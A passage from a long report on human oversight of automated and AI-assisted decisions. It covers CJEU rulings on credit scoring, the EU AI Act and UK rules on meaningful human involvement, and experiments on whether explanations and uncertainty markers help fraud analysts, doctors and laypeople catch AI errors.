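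A vendor whose fraud score nearly always leads banks to close accounts could now face the argument that succeeded against SCHUFA, even if its contract describes the score as advice. The law is less clear when the tool and the analyst belong to the same organisation, because SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another. A regulator can still ask whether the analyst's involvement was only token.

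### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the affected person can learn

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because her finances were too weak, according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information the agency later gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did little to explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The authority enforcing that ruling declined to make the agency disclose more, and CK went back to court.

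In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency could say that she would have got the contract if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

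Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. The judges held that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. They ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. They also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

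The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for AI assistants that give reasons for their recommendations. A fluent rationale may leave out what drove the recommendation, much as "equal weighting" did not explain why CK was refused. An analyst who passes it on to a customer may unknowingly give an inaccurate explanation.

### The EU AI Act

The right that CK won applies to automated decisions, so an organisation that can show real human involvement may owe a weaker explanation, even if an AI recommendation shaped the analyst's view. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers decisions in which both a human and an AI system took part. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those listed in Annex III, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. They also include AI in products such as medical devices that need outside safety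 checks under the laws in Annex I.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness is a weak remedy, since knowing that people stop reading after 50 prompts doesn't reduce the number an analyst has to review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act for placing this duty on developers when workplace design also causes the bias. They question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

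The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on security cameras to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The benefit of the second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each person misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9%, but if the second person always defers to the first, the pair will miss 30%, the same as one person alone.

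Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what an accountable analyst needs, but neither article sets a minimum time per case, and nor does SB 1120. Article 86 gives a person significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most Annex III uses, even when a human made the final decision.

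Many analysts in this field work outside these rules. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. In banks, such AI comes under separate anti-money-laundering and model-risk rules. The annex also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of private insurance claims.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the core rules for high-risk systems less than two weeks before they were due. The stated reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, the timetable is as follows.

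| Provision | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, design for oversight | Developers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 26, competent overseers | Deployers | The same dates |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | Deployers | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect so far |

Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that provisions the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But the article's right to an explanation only covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public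 authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Someone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would probably face the objection that it doesn't cover any system yet, so the GDPR remains the more useful law.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

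The same Act sets a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A Cigna doctor clicking through 50 denials had that opportunity, so the denials would pass this test, but they would almost certainly fail the ordinary one, which depends on how the doctor used the opportunity.

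A British reform has also given organisations, such as employers, less reason to pretend that a person made a decision when software did. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. However, a right of challenge mainly helps people who use it, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal.

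In its draft guidance, the ICO gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

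The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Helping to design the system doesn't count, and neither do occasional spot checks, which leave some decisions unchecked. In the 1,000-alert example, reading a random 90 of the 900 closures caught more errors than approving them all unread. But if those closures had significantly affected people, the other 810 would count as solely automated. The ICO's test determines which legal duties apply, and a process that fails it may still be the safer one.

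In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO found the same confusion among employers. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated. In one case study, a manager has access to every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. The manager reads the "green" applications and some of the "amber" ones, but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so a manager using the same system throughout can make a human decision about some applicants and only a token one about others.

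This guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator planned to publish the final version in the summer, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over from the ICO on 30 September. The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still refers to "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027.

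### Green's objection

Tests like these assume that a competent person with enough authority can oversee an algorithm effectively. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that all of them relied on abilities that people had not shown in experiments. People often follow bad algorithmic advice, reject good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. Explanations and training had not reliably solved these problems.

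Green's second objection is that such rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency or vendor can answer criticism of an inaccurate or discriminatory tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because the score would not be the determining factor and judges would see written warnings about its limits. If the warnings don't change how judges use the score, they mostly protect it from criticism. The official who was supposed to correct the tool may then take the blame for its errors, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

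The evidence for the first objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Most experiments test whether people improve the accuracy of individual predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An official may do better at noticing that a file belongs to someone else, or at listening to an applicant whose circumstances the software never recorded. People may also value being heard by a person even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. But these benefits require the official to read the file or speak to the applicant, so they don't justify a signature given in seconds.

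Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone suffers harm. The proposal is better suited to a benefits agency that keeps one system for years than to a private company whose vendor updates its model every few weeks, since each update could make the earlier evidence out of date.

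### Designing oversight for fallible people

Johann Laux of the University of Oxford also accepts that overseers are unreliable, but would keep them and design institutions to compensate for their weaknesses. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrows from democracies, which hold elections and divide power because they do not assume that officials will behave well. Laux's six proposed principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

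In an insurance company, this could mean that reviewers write down their reasons, rotate out of the role before habit sets in, and decide the most serious cases in pairs. The team that buys the software would have no say over the reviewers' pay, and an outside body could inspect their work. These measures don't depend on any single reviewer staying alert, but they cost money. Laux's argument draws on political theory, so we can't tell from it how many errors each measure would prevent. Rotation might do harm if recognising unusual cases takes experience.

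Regulators could press for some of this under existing law. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and it lets regulators obtain any information they need to investigate. A company that says its analysts make the decisions can therefore expect regulators to ask for proof.

| What the company says | What a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|
| Analysts examine every case | Logs of which documents they opened, and how long they spent on easy and difficult cases |
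| Analysts can refuse | Overrides that took effect, along with the analysts' targets, scorecards and bonus rules |
| Analysts understand the system | Training records, and the error rates the company gave them |
| Analysts catch mistakes | Results from seeded cases and from second reviews by people who had not seen the first decision |
| Analysts have enough time | The number of cases, the time a proper review takes and the staff hours available |

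The last of these requires only arithmetic. If one manager rejects 1,200 applicants in a 40-hour week, each application gets at most two minutes on average. A regulator could question the company's account on that basis before checking any logs.

The ICO has already suggested some of this evidence. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers should also be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

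Seeded cases would provide the most direct evidence, but neither the GDPR nor the British Act specifically requires them, so a regulator may have no results to inspect. It could still ask how the company knows that its reviewers notice mistakes. A company that could show only signatures would struggle to answer, and the regulator could then treat its decisions as solely automated.

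## Whether explanations help: experiments with fraud analysts

Researchers have tested whether explanations help professional fraud analysts tell when software is wrong, and the results have been mostly disappointing. A company may still point to the explanations on analysts' screens when a regulator asks how they catch mistakes, on the reasoning that people who can see why software recommended something can tell when it is wrong.

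### Four outcomes

An explanation could improve several different things. For an analyst who reviews purchases at an online shop, they are:

- understanding the model, which means being able to predict what risk score it will give a purchase;
- understanding the case, such as knowing that an unfamiliar delivery address is the customer's holiday home;
- detecting the model's errors, which means noticing when a score is wrong and overriding it;
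- final accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out to be right.

An explanation can help analysts predict a model's score or make more accurate decisions without helping them understand the case or detect errors. An analyst who knows that new addresses raise the score can predict the score without knowing who lives at the address. Final accuracy can rise even if nobody detects an error, because people who follow a good model more often will be right more often. An accountable analyst needs to understand the case and detect errors, but experiments often measure only score prediction and final accuracy, or ask people whether they liked the explanation.

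### How software divides a score among its causes

Many fraud systems explain a score with a feature attribution, which divides the score among its inputs. SHAP, the best-known method, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payoff among cooperating players.

Suppose a model gives the average purchase a risk score of 200 out of 1,000 but gives one purchase 550. For simplicity, assume it uses only two features, a new delivery address and a large amount. The calculation has four steps.

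1. Start from the average score of 200, as if nothing were known about the purchase.
2. Work out the expected score when only some features are known. The software fills in the unknown ones with values from other purchases and averages the model's answers. Say this gives 300 for the address alone and 250 for the amount alone.
3. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order. If the address comes first, it adds 100 points and the amount then adds 250. If the amount comes first, it adds 50 and the address then adds 300.
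4. Average each feature's contributions. The address gets (100 + 300) / 2 = 200 points and the amount gets (250 + 50) / 2 = 150, which together make up the difference between 200 and 550.

For a model with d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A model with 111 features has more than 10³³ such sets, so practical software estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

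The result depends on how the software fills in the unknown features. Using zeros, averages, values from random purchases or values from similar ones can each produce a different explanation of the same score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions. All of them explain the score, not the purchase, so SHAP assigns 200 points to the address and 150 to the amount even if the customer in the example is honest.

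### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested feature attributions at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. One client, an online retailer, used a model that sent purchases to human analysts when it was uncertain about them. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 of these past purchases. They saw only the transaction data for 200, the data and the model's score for another 200, and all of this plus an explanation for the remaining 900. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter each generated explanations for 300 purchases. Every explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

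The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score added, and between 57% and 60% with an explanation. Half the purchases were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Decisions took about 60 seconds with the data alone, 45 with the score, and between 43 and 50 with an explanation. The score seemed to make analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, even though Jesus and colleagues used a fairly lenient 10% threshold.

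The three methods also produced different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 24%. An analyst who repeated the displayed reasons to an auditor might therefore have given mostly different ones with another tool.

### The second experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made it more like their real job. Jesus and colleagues had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, but the new experiment kept the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could now escalate a purchase to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two new conditions served as placebos,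 one showing randomly chosen features as the explanation and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The new experiment also measured mistakes in dollars. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a loss of $300, because it can attract more fraud and lead to penalties from card processors. Declining an honest $100 purchase counted as a loss of only $80, because the customer might pay another way and would probably come back. The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Amarasinghe and colleagues set these weights after collecting the data, using sales records and the analysts' advice, so another shop might reasonably choose different ones.

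| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
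| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score made analysts significantly more accurate, as well as faster. They also escalated only 2.2% of purchases, down from 5.9%. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating less often.

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or reduced losses compared with the score alone, and together they made analysts significantly slower. The random features did about as well as the real explanations. Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds with explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference amounts to seven or eight cases. It could easily be chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a harmful effect of that size.

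Explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They rated the placebo explanations as much poorer information, but their decisions hardly changed.

Interviews afterwards suggested why. One analyst ignored explanations that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result, while another double-checked them. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily check against other data, and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. They also said they regularly received feedback on their mistakes at work. The experiment did not provide this feedback, which might have helped them learn to use the explanations better.

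The order of the conditions is another weakness. All three analysts saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, with the placebos last. By then they may have become quicker or learned to ignore the explanations, which would make the placebos look better than they were.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

The results disagree partly because the share of fraud differed. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right 50% of the time in the first experiment and 85% in the second, and the 85% is higher than the accuracy in any row of the table. But if all purchases had the same value, that person would also have lost about 13% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, as in the 1,000-alert example.

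If the first experiment's error rates held in a queue with 15% fraud, analysts would be about 77% accurate with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with explanations. The data alone would no longer give the highest accuracy, so that finding depended on the artificial mix of purchases. But the score would still give the lowest, so the mix alone can't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may perform badly when half the purchases are fraudulent. Chance and the analysts' growing experience are also possible causes, and the second experiment changed too much at once to separate them.

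The other changes affected what the results meant. Measuring money showed that the score's gain in accuracy was worth little, because it came almost entirely from approving more honest purchases, and wrongly declining one costs relatively little. The placebos showed that even if explanations did improve decisions, their content might not be the reason. The two experiments disagree less about explanations than they seem to, because Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy with explanations in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

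Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at Feedzai, have since reached a similar conclusion in a larger study. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions of SHAP they tested reliably improved participants' accuracy, but three substantially raised their confidence. Versions that scored well on standard technical measures, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, were no clearer to participants.

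Participants were also much less accurate when the model's score was far off, which could mean that they followed its errors or that the same cases were hard for both them and the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias in the higher confidence. The worry is reasonable, but confidence alone doesn't show that anyone followed the model against other evidence.

### Predictable models and unnoticed errors

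Feature attributions give a partial view of a complex model, but a simple model's whole formula can fit on the screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing the formula makes a model easier to check. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions made practically identical predictions.

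People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting what the model would say. On ordinary flats, following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of how few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula had the cause of this error in front of them, but they corrected it less than people who couldn't see the formula.

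Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the flat. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than people who had seen it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out that certain flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This information about the case helped people detect errors, although information about the model had not.

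House prices are a less specialised subject than payment fraud, and a professional valuer would probably have noticed the three bathrooms. Even so, the result shows that people who can predict a model's output may not be able to catch its mistakes. An organisation therefore can't establish that its analysts can correct the assistant by testing whether they understand it.

### Explanations that increase agreement

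Earlier experiments often found that explanations improved accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that this happened only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the two together. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, almost anything that makes the person agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content.

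Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Across three sets of tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Successful teamwork of this kind is not typical. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a human reviewer can therefore lower accuracy, though someone still has to handle the cases that the AI cannot.

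Results from medicine are more favorable to explanations, though less so on close examination. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Benefits were reported in 38, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance, so at least seven reported both benefits and problems. These counts give a small laboratory test the same weight as a large trial. They also can't show whether the benefits came from better checking or from greater agreement with an accurate AI.

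### Skin diagnoses explained by a language model

Language models can write explanations in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a list of features but may also be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on members of the public and on doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the earlier preprint.

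In the first part, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a model from 2023. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

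| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. We would expect this pattern if people simply agreed with the AI more. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would beat the plain prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An organisation that looked only at final accuracy would choose written explanations, even though they left people least able to reject the AI's mistakes.

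The quality of the written explanations didn't protect people. When the AI was right, they trusted these explanations more than the heat maps and similar photographs, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. The explanations seldom described symptoms that weren't there. More often they applied a real warning sign to an ambiguous picture. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. Asymmetry can be a sign of melanoma, but a layperson couldn't judge how much it mattered.

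In the second part, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The plain prediction helped most and the written explanation least, though the difference between them was not statistically significant. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy.

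Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience that comes from expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas for others it may become "part of the evidence that convinces them". But doctors who were nearly always wrong without AI could not have become much less accurate with it. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did in the same task.

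Even that comparison has a weakness, because the study classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A student who ignored the AI but didn't know the disease would also fit this description. The written explanations had one clear benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI. This could help them recognise when to ask for a second opinion.

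Specialists may gain more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how accurately 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma when given a plain AI prediction and when given an explained one. With explanations, their balanced accuracy, the average of how well they recognised melanoma and how well they ruled it out, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. However, only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier article, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes explanations that resemble those of dermatologists. A specialist can check whether the image shows the feature named in the explanation, which few laypeople could do.

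### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easier. A route drawn through a maze is an ideal explanation because tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall takes far less effort than solving the maze.

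Feature attributions rarely work like that. An analyst can confirm that a delivery address is new, but honest customers also move house or send presents. The analyst still has to check the customer's history to find out whether the purchase is fraudulent, so reading the attribution adds work, which fits the slower decisions in the second Feedzai experiment. A written rationale that only describes the pattern as suspicious has the same problem. It is more useful if it cites a particular payment or login that the analyst can open, as some tools for bank alerts do, and if it includes evidence both for and against the recommendation.

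Explanations can also help when the analyst knows something that the model doesn't. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which an AI had labelled a loan as high risk. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if they learned that it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by about a quarter, and it rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. Analysts may therefore need training to see how an explanation fits with what they already know.

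People may also have reasons to avoid explanations. In another of Chan's experiments, participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants who earned more when loans were repaid were especially likely to avoid explanations that might involve race or gender. If analysts have to click to open an explanation, they may therefore skip it in the cases where knowing the answer would be most awkward.

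An organisation can test whether its own explanations help by combining the Feedzai placebos with seeded cases in which the recommendation is wrong. It would show some analysts the recommendation alone, some the real explanation and some a plausible explanation taken from another case, then compare how many wrong recommendations each group caught and how long they took. If analysts do no better with the real explanation than with the one from another case, they are not using its content to check the recommendation. The test should also include correct recommendations, since analysts would catch every error if an explanation made them reject everything.

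## Whether showing uncertainty helps: percentages, hedging phrases and sets of answers

An uncertainty marker warns the analyst more directly than an explanation does, because it shows how likely the AI is to be wrong. It can be a percentage, a hedging phrase such as "I'm not sure", or a set of possible answers instead of one. In experiments, people respond to all of these, but their decisions don't always become more accurate, partly because a warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't supply the right one.

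### Calibration and discrimination

A good marker needs both calibration and discrimination. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping cases with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. Discrimination is how well the marker separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

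Suppose an assistant handles 400 alerts and gets 320 right. It is right about 270 of the 300 routine alerts (90%) but only 50 of the 100 unusual ones (50%). The table compares three markers the assistant could show an analyst who has time to check 100 alerts and starts with the least certain.

| Marker | Shown on routine alerts | Shown on unusual alerts | Calibration error | AUC | Mistakes found |
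|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.50 | About 20 of 80 |
| Informative | 90% | 50% | 0 points | 0.73 | 50 of 80 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 17 points | 0.73 | 50 of 80 |

The constant marker is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which alerts to check. The overconfident marker ranks the alerts as well as the informative one, but an analyst who sees "90%" may not check the alert. An organisation that knows how often the assistant was right at each level can correct the overconfident marker by replacing 99% with 90% and 90% with 50%. Relabelling can't improve the constant marker because it is the same for every alert.

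People may not act on a single accuracy figure for the whole system, even though it could tell them how far to trust the system in general. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, so if the AI was as accurate as usual, they must have rejected much of its correct advice. Participants who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer. The published statistics imply that the experiment had only about 27 participants.

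### What readers understand by "likely"

Intelligence agencies had to work out how to express uncertainty long before the problem arose for AI assistants. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 included statements of confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the resulting standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties each phrase for likelihood to a range of probabilities.

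| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges suit forecasts about foreign governments better than routine alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a day, 99.8% of the assistant's 900 recommended closures were right, which is above the highest range. Calling every closure "almost certain" to be harmless would imply between 9 and 45 missed attacks, but there were two.

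ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence. Writers must not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. AI assistants often show one percentage that could mean either. An assistant might give a 60% chance that an alert is harmless because the full login history shows mixed signs, or because the history failed to load. In the second case, the analyst should get the history before deciding.

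Without an agreed scale, readers interpret the same word differently. In an earlier survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers, who read the reports, consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts, who wrote them. Numbers avoid this problem. The CIA describes a January 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages in two of its main report series.

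Readers of AI answers respond strongly to wording too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure", 68% after "I'm fairly sure", 80% after "I'm pretty certain" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be only four people, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

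### Hedges in AI answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges help people avoid wrong answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right about four questions and wrong about four. One of these groups saw plain answers. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

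| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The group without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement rate is only how often they reached the same answer independently. They were also the most accurate, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

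The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges still helped, apparently by making people check more. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The effect may also have spread to the unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, this group was right about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw only plain answers.

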